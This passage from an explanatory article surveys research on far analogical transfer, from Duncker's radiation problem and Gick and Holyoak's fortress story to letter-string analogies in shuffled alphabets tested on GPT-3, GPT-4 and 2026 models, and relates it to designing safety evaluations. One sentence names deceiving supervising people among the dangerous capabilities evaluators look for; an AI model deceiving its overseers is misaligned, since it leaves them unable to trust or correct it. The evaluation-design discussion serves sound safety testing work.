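# Far analogical transfer in language models: how it is measured and what it means for safety evaluations

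## Far transfer and how psychologists measured it

Analogical transfer means using what was learned in one situation to deal with another that has the same underlying pattern. Psychologists call it near transfer when the two situations also look alike, as when a student who has worked out where two trains meet uses the same method on a problem about two boats. In far transfer, the situations differ in their objects and setting and share only their relational structure, which is how the parts of each situation relate to one another. Histories of science contain many examples, such as comparing an atom to a solar system or a gas to a swarm of billiard balls.

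Researchers have recently begun to ask whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do the same. This matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities, because a model that can borrow a method from an unrelated field might reach a result by steps its testers never thought of. Most of the methods for studying far transfer come from psychology, and many of them go back to a single puzzle about a tumour.

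### The tumour and the fortress

The puzzle, known as the radiation problem, comes from a 1945 monograph by the German psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor's patient has a malignant stomach tumour and will die without treatment, but surgery is impossible. A high-intensity ray would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in its path, while a low-intensity ray would harm neither. The task is to work out how the doctor can use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the healthy tissue.

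Psychologists are interested in the convergence solution, which is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they do damage only where they meet. Radiotherapists do something similar. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, report that only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects found this solution, both after prompting. Many more suggested reaching the tumour by cutting a path or inserting a tube (40%), which the problem rules out, or sending the ray down the oesophagus (29%). Part of the difficulty seems to be that people don't think of a ray as something they can divide. More people found the solution when Duncker wrote "particles" instead of "rays".

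Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, then at the University of Michigan, wanted to know whether a story from a remote domain could supply the missing idea. In their story a dictator rules a country from a fortress at its centre, with roads running out from it like the spokes of a wheel. A general has an army large enough to take the fortress, but the dictator has mined the roads. Small groups can pass safely; a large force would set off the mines, and nearby villages would suffer too. The general divides the army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them all arrive together. The parts of the story line up with the parts of the medical problem:

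| Fortress story | Radiation problem |
|---|---|
| General | Doctor |
| Army | Rays |
| Fortress in the middle of the country | Tumour inside the body |
| The whole army cannot use one road | High-intensity rays cannot use one path |
| One small group is too weak to take the fortress | One weak ray is too weak to harm the tumour |
| Small groups take different roads and arrive together | Weak rays come from different directions and meet at the tumour |

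The fortress story is the source, the domain in which a person learns the structure, and the radiation problem is the target, the domain in which the person applies it. Transfer takes at least two processes. Retrieval is bringing a useful source to mind without being told which one to use. Mapping is matching the source's parts and relations to those of the target so that the solution carries over. Theories of analogy differ on what else to include, but Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, note that all of them include these two.

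Gick and Holyoak suggest that mapping starts from a few similar relations. For example, a reader may notice that the fortress and the tumour are each in the middle of something, and so pair them. The reader can then expect paired things to play parallel roles, and can adapt the general's plan by replacing the general with the doctor and the army with the rays. The match need not be perfect. The mines threaten the army, whereas the rays threaten the tissue around them, and nothing in the medical problem corresponds to the roads. A very detailed comparison runs into these mismatches, but a comparison can also be too vague to give a usable solution. One student, who had read a version in which the general learns of an unguarded road, concluded only that the general had new information and that perhaps the doctor needed some too.

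Mapping turned out to be the easy step. In the first experiment, ten students read the fortress story and then worked on the radiation problem. They were told to use the story as a hint and were allowed to look back at it. All ten produced the convergence solution, three of them after a reminder. None of the ten students without a story did. Among students who read the version with the unguarded road, 70% proposed an open passage into the body. Among those who read a version in which the general tunnels under the mines, 80% proposed some kind of operation, although the problem forbids it. Each story made its own solution more common, so the effect was plainly more than a general boost to inventiveness.

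A larger experiment used printed booklets, with no experimenter to encourage people toward the answer. Of those who read the story, 76% found the solution, compared with 8% of those who didn't. Gick and Holyoak also tested a version in which the general spreads out his troops for an impressive parade instead of an attack. His solution was the same, but his problem no longer matched the one people had to solve, and the rate fell to 49%.

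Without a hint, few students retrieved the fortress story when solving the radiation problem. In the fourth experiment, students memorised three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, for what they thought was a recall test. A few minutes later they received the radiation problem. Of the 12 who also read a sentence saying that one of the stories might help, 11 (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 who did not read that sentence, 3 (20%) found it, though two of these gave incomplete answers and said they had not thought of using the stories. Both groups had recalled the fortress story equally well. The students who failed therefore remembered the story, and the hinted group had shown that students could apply it, but they did not notice that it was relevant.

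The groups were small, but the gap was very large. In a fifth experiment, without the two distracting stories, 43% solved the problem before a hint and 76% by the end. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, later repeated the comparison and again found a significant advantage for people with a hint. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, give round figures for a typical experiment of this kind: 10% solve the problem with no story, 30% with the story, and 75% with the story and a hint. Subtracting the first figure from the second leaves perhaps 20% who noticed the analogy for themselves. Holyoak and Koh add that even this may be too high, because anyone who reads a story and then immediately receives a problem from the same experimenter has reason to suspect a connection.

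Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tested whether better teaching could close the gap. Asking people to summarise a single story, or giving them its underlying principle in words or as a diagram, helped little. It helped more to give people two stories with the same solution and ask how they were alike. Many then worked out a general schema, a description of the common pattern without the particulars, and the better the schema, the more likely the person was to solve the new problem. The verbal principles and diagrams also became useful when people had two stories.

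### Why the right story does not come to mind

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) sets out structure-mapping theory, the most influential account of what makes an analogy and, indirectly, of why people miss so many. The theory distinguishes attributes from relations. An attribute belongs to one object, such as the sun being yellow or hot. A relation holds between objects, such as a planet revolving around the sun. An analogy pairs each object in the source with one object in the target so that the relations among the source objects also hold among the target objects, whatever the objects themselves are like. For example, an electron can be paired with a planet because both revolve around something, though they have very little else in common.

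Comparisons can be sorted by whether they rely on shared attributes, shared relations, or both. "Milk is like water" relies on both and is ordinary similarity. "Heat is like water" is an analogy because it relies only on relations, in that both flow from where there is more to where there is less. Saying that a glass tabletop gleamed like water claims only a likeness of appearance. These categories lie on a continuum, and most real comparisons fall somewhere between them.

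Two situations usually share more relations than anyone would want to carry across, so Gentner's theory includes a rule for choosing among them, the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Higher-order relations, such as "causes" or "prevents", hold the system together by linking one relation to another. In the solar system, the sun attracts the planet, and this attraction is part of what causes the planet to revolve. People carry this whole chain over to the atom. They leave behind the relation that the sun is hotter than the planet, because it explains nothing about the orbit. Gentner (2025) describes general agreement that analogical mapping works by aligning relations in this way.

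Researchers have disagreed somewhat about where to draw the line between surface and structure. Holyoak and Koh count a feature as structural if it matters to achieving the goal. Swapping a fortress for a tumour is a surface change, because the plan only requires a target in the centre. Limiting the hospital to one ray machine would be a structural change, because it blocks the plan. In most of the experiments here, the two definitions classify features in much the same way.

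If people judge analogies by their relations, they might also search memory by relations. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) tested this in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*. Thirty students read 32 short stories. In one, a hawk named Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. The hunter shoots and misses, Karla offers him some of her feathers, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at hawks again. About a week later, the students read 18 new stories and wrote down any old story that came to mind. For some students, the story meant to recall Karla was an analogy with the same chain of causes but different objects, in which a small country that makes clever computers survives a badly aimed missile attack, sells computers to the attacker and wins a promise of peace. Others read a story with similar objects but a different plot, in which an eagle gives a sportsman her tail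 feathers in return for a promise, and he then shoots her with a bolt carrying those feathers.

The look-alike stories reminded students of the original 78% of the time, and the analogies 44%. The students then rated, on a scale of one to five, how well one could draw conclusions about one story from the other. The analogies scored 4.40, but the look-alikes, which had reminded students of the original more often, scored 2.80, barely above the 2.74 for stories that shared only isolated events with the original.

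A later experiment in the same paper suggests that participants had understood the causal structure of the old stories, since people who had to choose between possible matches could tell them apart by their relations. Gentner and colleagues model the pattern as a two-stage search in which the first stage retrieves many candidates and the second selects the best of them.

Holyoak and Koh found a milder version of the effect. Their source story was about repairing the filament inside a sealed lightbulb with several weak beams. The beams were either lasers, which resemble X-rays, or ultrasound, which resembles them less. The reason for using weak beams was either that a strong one would break the glass, which matches the radiation problem, or that no strong one was available, which does not. Without a hint, 69% of students solved the radiation problem when both the beam and the reason were similar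 to those in the problem, and 13% did when neither was. The two similarities mattered about equally. After a hint, the type of beam made almost no difference (68% for lasers, 64% for ultrasound), but the reason for using weak beams still mattered (78% when it matched the radiation problem, 54% when it did not).

The studies agree that surface similarity, the likeness in objects, words or setting, matters more for finding a source than for using it, but they disagree on how strongly it dominates retrieval. Gentner and colleagues suggest that in a problem-solving task people discard useless reminders before reporting them, which would make memory look more selective than it is.

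### How far is far?

Calling the radiation experiments "far" transfer hides a good deal, because the fortress and the tumour are remote in subject matter while the two tasks took place minutes apart, in the same room, on paper. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, blame this kind of looseness for a century of inconclusive argument over whether far transfer happens at all. They propose nine dimensions, three for what a person transfers and six for the contexts of learning and use. Gick and Holyoak's experiment with the memorised stories comes out on them roughly like this:

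| Dimension | What can differ | Memorised fortress story |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | A general idea for a solution |
| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or choice of approach | Choice of approach |
| Memory demands | Applying a known method, or also recognising that it applies | Both, unless there is a hint |
| Knowledge domain | Subject matter | Far: warfare to medicine |
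| Physical context | Place | Near: one session |
| Temporal context | Time elapsed | Near: a few minutes |
| Functional context | Purpose of the activity | Moderate: recall test to problem solving |
| Social context | Alone or with others | Near: individual work both times |
| Modality | Written, spoken, practical | Near: written both times |

Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to look for a single figure for the size of far transfer, because a result on one row is weak evidence about the others.

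*Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) tested whether transfer survives a delay and a change of setting. When students read two stories and attempted the radiation problem straight afterwards, 47% of those who had compared the stories solved it without a hint, against 16% of those who had not. In a further test, students spent half an hour on questionnaires from an unrelated study between the stories and the problem, and some also waited a week and changed rooms. Unprompted solutions fell to 10 or 11% after half an hour and 6 or 7% after a week, whether or not the students had compared the stories. These rates are about the same as for people who read no story. With a hint, 65% of the half-hour group and 42% of the one-week group could still produce the solution, so they had not forgotten the stories.

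Delay alone does not explain this. Holyoak and Koh tested students whose psychology textbook explained Duncker's problem, three to seven days after they had discussed it in class, and gave them the lightbulb problem without mentioning the course. Of these students, 81% produced the convergence solution, compared with 10% of students with other textbooks. The laser in the lightbulb problem resembles Duncker's X-ray much more than an army does, and the textbook had illustrated the solution with pictures. People seem able to transfer an idea after several days if surface similarities help them recall it. Catrambone and Holyoak did eventually increase unprompted transfer from remote stories after a week, but this took three stories, detailed questions directing students to the relevant features, and a problem reworded to emphasize what it shared with the stories.

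The human baseline for unprompted far transfer is therefore low, at least for novices, so a language model that misses a remote analogy is doing what most students do. Nearly all the participants in these experiments were undergraduates with no special knowledge of the problem, and much of the evidence comes from one puzzle and others like it. Experts probably do better. Gentner and colleagues cite work in which expert mathematicians, like novices, often thought first of problems that merely looked similar, but were quicker to reject them. For everyone else, the most dependable remedy is still the one from 1983, comparing examples, which Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call the best-established way to promote relational transfer.

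### What changes when the subject is a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and produces more text piece by piece. In initial training, a program runs the network on an enormous body of writing, from web pages and books to computer code, and adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers then train the model further, which is called post-training. They use fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A user then gives the model a prompt, the text it responds to.

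A safety evaluation is meant to show whether a model can or would do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, help make a weapon or deceive the people supervising it. Evaluators usually give the model tasks in a closed environment and examine both its results and how it reached them. Transfer matters because evaluators have to choose those tasks in advance, and a test built around familiar ways of doing harm is less informative if the model can adapt an unfamiliar one from another field.

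The psychologists' design has to be adapted for language models. Gick and Holyoak could assume that their students had never connected fortresses with tumours, and they checked by asking, then excluded the data of a student who had met the problem before. Petersen and colleagues observe that for a model, the memory in which retrieval takes place is the training data. That data covers almost every domain and surely includes many discussions of Duncker's problem alongside the general's solution. "Far" can therefore mean distant in topic or distant from anything in the training data, and a task can be far in one sense but not the other. Warfare and medicine are distant topics, but the link between this story and this problem may be well within the training data, so a model that produces it may only be repeating a textbook. Conversely, a small change to a very familiar exercise can keep the same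 topic but create a task unlike anything in the training data.

When the items of a test, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data, researchers call this contamination. Psychologists do not consider the problem new in principle. Holyoak and Koh's students with the helpful textbook were in a similar position, except that the experimenters knew exactly who had read what. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how early reports of analogical ability in language models met with the objection that contamination or surface pattern matching could explain them.

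Outsiders can seldom search the training data of a leading model, so test designers write new items or alter old ones. The training data must still cover both the source and the target, or the model would have nothing to transfer, but it must not contain the connection between them. That is hard to prove without access to the data.

Contamination makes a model look better at analogy than it is, but an auxiliary demand, a skill that the test requires besides the one it is meant to measure, can make it look worse. In Gick and Holyoak's study, students also needed to know some anatomy. One student who had read about the unguarded road matched the fortress to the tumour and the mined roads to the healthy tissue, and correctly concluded that the doctor must find one open way in, but she didn't think of the oesophagus. Gick and Holyoak gave her credit for the abstract idea. A scorer who accepted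 only concrete proposals would have recorded a failure of analogy, although her analogy was sound. With models, the extra demand may be as simple as counting positions in a list. Researchers usually check for this by testing that skill separately, or by removing the need for it and seeing whether the errors go away.

Hints are the hardest of these to keep out because a prompt is full of them. In Gick and Holyoak's fourth experiment, 92% of participants solved the problem with a one-sentence hint, compared with 20% without it. A prompt that puts the source story next to the target problem removes the need for retrieval and tests only mapping, the part that people find easy. An instruction to look for analogies is a weaker hint, and wording the target to bring out the shared feature, as Catrambone and Holyoak did on purpose, also gives something away. Evaluators may find scores both with and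 without hints useful, since the first indicate what a knowledgeable user could get out of a model and the second indicate what the model might find by itself. For tests without hints, the nearest equivalent to a week's delay and a different room is a prompt that contains no source, so that any analogy the model uses must come from its training.

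## Letter puzzles in invented alphabets

One of the first long disputes over analogy in language models was about letter-string analogies. In these puzzles, the solver sees one string change into another and must change a new string in the same way. For example, if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, most people change *i j k l* to *i j k m*, because the last letter moved forward by one. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy in a setting that requires little knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet.

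The ordinary alphabet appears countless times in any model's training data, and so do discussions of these puzzles. Researchers therefore began to reorder the alphabet. The result is a counterfactual task, a familiar task with its usual materials altered so that memorised answers do not help. Much of the dispute used this random reordering:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
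|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Letter** | x | y | l | k | w | b | f | z | t | n | j | r | q |
| **Position** | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| **Letter** | a | h | v | g | m | u | o | p | d | i | c | s | e |

### One puzzle worked by hand

Suppose *q a h v* becomes *q a h g*, and the solver must change *k w b f* in the same way, using the alphabet above.

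1. Compare the two strings in the example. The letters *q a h* stay, and *v* gives way to *g*.
2. Find *v* and *g* in the alphabet. *g* comes directly after *v*, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one.
3. Match the new string to the old one. The last letter of *k w b f* is *f*, so *f* plays the part of *v*.
4. Find *f* in the alphabet. The next letter is *z*.
5. Write the answer, *k w b z*.

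A solver who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would write *k w b g*.

This puzzle has an interval of 1 because the letter moves one place. In the version with an interval of 2, *q a h v* becomes *q a h m*. At the second step, the solver finds that *m* is two places after *v*, with *g* in between. At the fourth step, the solver moves two places on from *f*, past *z* to *t*, so the answer is *k w b t*.

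The solver could also do this by counting letter positions. The letter *v* is 16th and *m* is 18th, a difference of two. Since *f* is 7th, the answer ends in the 9th letter, *t*. Researchers later disagreed about whether a solver has to count like this.

The experiments use six rules, shown here with examples in the same alphabet:

| Rule | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | x y l k → x y l k w | x y l k → x y l k b |
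| Successor (move the last letter on) | x y l k → x y l w | x y l k → x y l b |
| Predecessor (move the first letter back) | y l k w → x l k w | l k w b → x k w b |
| Remove a repeated letter | x y y l k w → x y l k w | x l l w f t → x l w f t |
| Fix the sequence | x y l r w → x y l k w | x l w r t → x l w f t |
| Sort | x k l y w → x y l k w | x l f w t → x l w f t |

Many of these puzzles have more than one defensible answer. If *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*, the obvious rule is to sort the letters, which turns *h r q a j* into *j r q a h*. But the example also swaps the second and fourth letters, and doing the same to *h r q a j* gives *h a q r j*. Researchers count only the more abstract answer as correct, though some also check how many errors followed a valid alternative rule like this one.

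### GPT-3 and the shuffled alphabet

The dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on letter-string puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 did better on average, mostly because of its lead on the simplest puzzles, where the example and the new string differ only in their letters. Both did worse when the new string also differed in other ways, such as running backwards or doubling each letter, and the same types of puzzle tended to be hard for both (a correlation of 0.7). Webb and colleagues concluded that large models may have acquired an ability to reason by analogy without being trained for it directly.

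Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that nobody had ruled out contamination. ChatGPT supplied examples of such puzzles when asked, which is weak evidence that the puzzles were in its training data. Hodel and West then made the shuffled alphabet above and gave GPT-3 and 121 University of Washington students puzzles with an interval of 2. The students did about as well as on the original puzzles, but GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six rules. Its accuracy held up only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, where every letter of the answer is already in the question, so the solver never has to find a new one in the alphabet.

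Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They made seven alphabets each with 2, 5, 10 and 20 letters out of place, and added two lists of non-letter symbols. They recruited 136 people online and tested three OpenAI models on the same puzzles. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. As more letters moved, people's accuracy hardly changed but the models' accuracy fell, and it fell sharply again on the symbols.

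People are less robust on harder puzzles. In a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested 263 people, some of them on puzzles where the new string also differed from the example in length, direction or grouping. With one such difference, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 27%. With three, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 20%. With a new alphabet, the gap between people and models was therefore widest on easy puzzles.

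### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, accepted that models did badly in shuffled alphabets but gave a different reason. They argued that to work out a rule in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver must convert letters into positions by counting through a list, and language models were known to count poorly. On this view, counting is an auxiliary demand, and a model could fail because it counts badly even if it can reason by analogy.

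They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. They used Hodel and West's alphabet and recruited 99 people for puzzles with an interval of 1 and another 97 for puzzles with an interval of 2. GPT-4 on its own got 21.7% right, but when it could run code it did about as well as people. It usually wrote a short program, without being told to, that looked up each letter's position, and then worked out the rule from those positions. When the researchers told the same version not to run code, it got 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code rather than another difference between the two versions.

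GPT-4's errors also looked more human when it used code. Of these errors, 38% followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell had sorted by hand. They had found 22% for GPT-4 without code and about 6% for GPT-3. All of these percentages come from modest samples. Lewis and Mitchell's included 184 human errors and roughly 160 from each model.

A breakdown in a preprint of the same reply (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) makes the match with people less impressive. Checking the long answers by hand was slow, so the code version attempted only 120 puzzles, and it got 70 right. It failed all 20 puzzles that involved fixing a sequence, although 16 of those failures followed a valid alternative rule. The most useful evidence for the counting explanation comes from the puzzles on extending a sequence at interval 2, where GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong.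 In those nine, it wrongly assumed that the gap in the example was one place and didn't run code to measure it. In the tenth, it ran the code and answered correctly.

Contamination does not seem to explain the improvement. Hodel and West's puzzles were already online when GPT-4's training data was collected, but GPT-4 with code did just as well on a new alphabet. An older GPT-4, whose training data predated the puzzles, did just as badly without code as the newer one.

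Lewis and Mitchell had already run a check that makes the counting explanation harder to accept. They gave each model a fictional alphabet and asked which letter came before or after a given one. When at least one of the two letters was out of its usual place, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93% of the time. It made no mistakes on the symbols. GPT-3 was less accurate, at 76% to 85% for next letters that involved a displaced letter. In their later study, Lewis and Mitchell argued that solving a puzzle with an interval of 1 doesn't require knowing that *b* is the sixth letter. A solver needs only the idea of a next letter and an alphabet to apply it to, and GPT-4 did badly on the puzzles even though it had both.

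One of Webb and colleagues' own results suggests the opposite. They showed GPT-4 pairs of letters that were at most two places apart in the shuffled alphabet and asked for the interval between them. GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time.

Both results can be true because they measure different skills. GPT-4 could apply a relation that the question named ("what comes after *f*?") but could seldom identify a relation from its two ends ("how does *v* relate to *m*?"). Every successor puzzle requires both. The check therefore rules out one simple form of the counting explanation, that the model could not follow the order of a new alphabet, but not the narrower form that it could not reliably measure gaps. Whether measuring gaps still counts as an auxiliary demand is debatable, because identifying the relation in the example is a large part of solving an analogy, and a model that needs a program to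 do it is getting help with more than arithmetic.

Lewis and Mitchell add that counting goes against the spirit of the puzzles, which Hofstadter and Mitchell designed so that arithmetic would play no role. Webb and colleagues reply that turning letters into numbers is itself a way of mapping an unfamiliar problem onto a familiar one, as people do. Their reply has some merit, but looking up an item's position in a list is so routine in programming that it is weak evidence of any wider skill.

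Having to answer at once may also have held the models back in all of these experiments. Hodel and West limited GPT-3's output to 20 tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or less. Lewis and Mitchell ended each prompt with an open bracket and cut off the output where the model closed it. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it worked without code. Human participants could look back and forth between the puzzle and the alphabet for as long as they liked. A model that passes a test of each step separately may still fail when it has to combine the steps without writing down the intermediate results.

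Lewis and Mitchell chose short prompts because the original claim was about what models could do without help. Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write out its reasoning first, a method called chain of thought. Its accuracy rose but stayed clearly below that of people and of the version with code.

### Children, adults and a list of symbols

Children make a useful comparison because they are still learning to reason by analogy. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, gave the same short puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine at a Dutch school, and four language models, with about 55 runs of each model. All were given five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then five with the same rules in the Greek alphabet, then five in an ordered list of keyboard symbols such as the asterisk and the percent sign. The study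 presented the Greek letters and symbols to the children as "secret code" letters, and gave the models the Greek letters as written names, such as alpha and beta.

The table gives the average share of correct answers:

| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Children | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
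| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o nearly matched adults in the Latin alphabet, but with symbols, it and the other three models scored well below the children. Neither adults nor children did worse in the unfamiliar alphabets.

Stevenson and colleagues also tested whether the models could find the letter one or two places before or after a given letter. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy score was a third lower with symbols than with the Latin alphabet. Like Lewis and Mitchell's check, this suggests that a model can find neighbouring letters and still fail to use them in a puzzle. When the researchers tested each rule separately, the models could repeat a letter in any alphabet, which requires no knowledge of the alphabet's order. They struggled with the symbol alphabet when a rule required moving back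 one place or forward two. Stevenson and colleagues suspect that the models could not form a usable representation of a new alphabet while solving the puzzles, even though the prompt listed it in full.

The models also made literal errors that adults and children almost never made. A solver told that *a b* becomes *a c* and asked about *g h* can answer *g i* or, more literally, *g c*. Between 5% and 21% of the models' answers were literal, depending on the model.

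The paper appeared in 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024. The researchers also limited each answer to 10 tokens, which is enough for an answer but not for reasoning. Other choices favored the models. The researchers tried five wordings and reported the best, gave the models a worked example that people did not get, and kept the earlier puzzles in view so that the models could learn from them. The results are good evidence of what these four models could do immediately, but they provide little evidence of what the same models could have done with space to reason, and even less about later models.

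### The same puzzles in 2026

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five newer models on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles that Webb and colleagues had used. Each model attempted 600 puzzles at each interval, 100 for each of the six rules. The researchers varied GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. They ran the other four models on their makers' default settings.

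| Model | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

GPT-4 solved about one in five of these puzzles without code, while GPT-5.4 solved nearly all of them. At low effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at interval 1, almost ten points lower than at high effort, which supports the idea that models do better with more room to reason. Time alone does not explain the differences between models, because GLM-5.3 was both the slowest and the least accurate. It took about 64 seconds per puzzle, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4 at high effort.

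Long and colleagues compare these scores with a human baseline of 51.5% at interval 2, taken from Webb and colleagues' participants. Four of the models beat it and GLM-5.3 did not. The baseline is loose, partly because it depends a good deal on who takes the test. Webb and colleagues' participants found interval 2 much harder than interval 1, whereas Hodel and West's students did about as well on such puzzles as on the originals. The baseline also counts valid alternative answers as errors. If 39% of the participants' errors followed a valid rule, as in Lewis and Mitchell's sample, about 70% of their answers were defensible. By that rough estimate, Qwen3.8 would no longer be ahead of them, though accepting valid alternatives would raise the models' scores too.

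Fixing a broken sequence remained the most common weak point. At interval 2, Kimi K3 got 48% of these puzzles right, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8 3%. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst at sorting, with 30%. Some of the answers marked wrong may still have followed a valid rule, because Long and colleagues accepted only exact matches with the intended answer. When GPT-4 with code failed to fix sequences, most of its answers followed a valid alternative rule.

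Contamination is a more serious worry here than it was in 2024. Long and colleagues used a single alphabet, which had been online with its puzzles since 2023. GPT-5.4 may have been trained on them, and nobody has reported testing it on a new alphabet, as Webb and colleagues did with GPT-4. But the other four companies could have collected the same web pages, and their models did not all do well, so exposure probably does not fully explain GPT-5.4's performance. The sensitivity to effort is also more consistent with working out the answers than with remembering them.

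The early conclusion that language models cannot transfer a simple rule to a new alphabet was fair for GPT-3 and GPT-4 when they answered immediately, but it is wrong for language models in general. Difficulty with counting explains some of the failures, since GPT-4 improved greatly once it had a reliable way to measure gaps between letters. It does not explain failures on puzzles that required only the next letter, which the model could name. A low score from a model that had to answer in ten tokens is a poor guide to what it can do with more tokens.

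### Is a new alphabet far transfer?

Stevenson and colleagues describe the Greek alphabet as near transfer and the symbol list as far transfer. But even the symbol list is near transfer compared with going from the fortress problem to the tumour problem. In every alphabet, the puzzle has the same form, and the solver moves along an ordered list by the same rules. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the knowledge domain, purpose and medium barely change.

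An invented alphabet makes the order of the letters unfamiliar, at least until someone publishes the alphabet. The puzzles therefore test whether a model has learned "next" as a relation that can hold in any sequence or only as a set of facts about particular letters. Failure is informative because a model that lacks the general relation would also have trouble with more distant analogies. Success shows only that the model meets one requirement for far transfer.

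Another set of puzzles from the original study comes closer to far transfer. If *a b c* becomes *a b d*, then *cold cool warm* should become *cold cool hot*, which applies the idea of a next item to temperatures instead of letters. GPT-3 did well on these puzzles overall but failed on letter puzzles that changed only the order of the alphabet. A new topic was easier for it than a new order, presumably because its training data included many examples of temperature words in order but no alphabet that begins *x y l k*.

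None of these puzzles tests retrieval, the step where most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed, because the example always appears beside the string to be changed.

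## Finding a distant analogy unprompted

One way to test retrieval in a language model is to put a story early in a conversation and a problem later, without hinting that they are related, and see whether the model connects them. Because the whole conversation is part of the model's input, a model that misses the connection has failed to use the story rather than forgotten it, as a person might.

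### Two stories and two business problems

Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026) ran a test of this kind on people and models in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, and added a choice between sources. Gick and Holyoak's experiments had only one useful story. This test had two stories and two business problems, and each story was the right source for one problem and the wrong source for the other.

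The first story is the radiation case, which now serves as the source. Its convergence solution also works for a problem about supplying a factory in a city. The second story is about dolphins and involves survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing a conclusion only from the cases that remain visible. A human-resources problem about a pilot study involves the same mistake.

The human participants were 199 students at a business school in France. They read, summarised and rated both stories, then had six minutes to work on one of the two problems. Some received a hint that they could use one of the stories, without being told which.

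Eight models went through the same steps. Each made 16 fresh attempts at each problem with the hint and 16 without it, for a total of 512 trials. Three of the models (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 3 mini and o3-mini) were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other five were GPT-4, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. GPT-5 scored the answers by how well they followed the intended pattern of causes. Its scores agreed with human coding on 82% of the students' answers and up to 93% of the models'.

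The students found both problems hard:

| Problem | Solved without a hint | Solved with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| Human resources | 20.3% | 37% |

The hint made almost no difference on the factory problem, which is very different from the result in the fortress experiments. This suggests that these students struggled to apply the radiation story even when they knew that one of the two stories would help. Sen and colleagues think that having to choose between stories made their task harder than the original. That is plausible, but the problems were also new, and the study had no single-story version to separate the two explanations.

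The models did better. Without a hint, they generally solved 10% to 50% of the problems. With one, the reasoning models solved 60% to 100%. Most of the other models solved the factory problem only 10% to 50% of the time even with a hint, though DeepSeek V3 did better.

### Overlooking a story and misusing one

A correct answer does not prove that the solver used the story, so Sen and colleagues also asked people and models which story they had used. From the replies they calculated two rates. Recall is how often solvers used a story when it was the right one for their problem. Precision is how often a story was the right one when solvers used it. The students' replies without a hint show how this works:

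| | Radiation story | Dolphin story |
|---|---|---|
| Right story, used | 3 | 13 |
| Right story, not used | 45 | 46 |
| Wrong story, used | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong story, not used | 55 | 48 |
| **Recall** | 3 of 48 (6%) | 13 of 59 (22%) |
| **Precision** | 3 of 7 (43%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |

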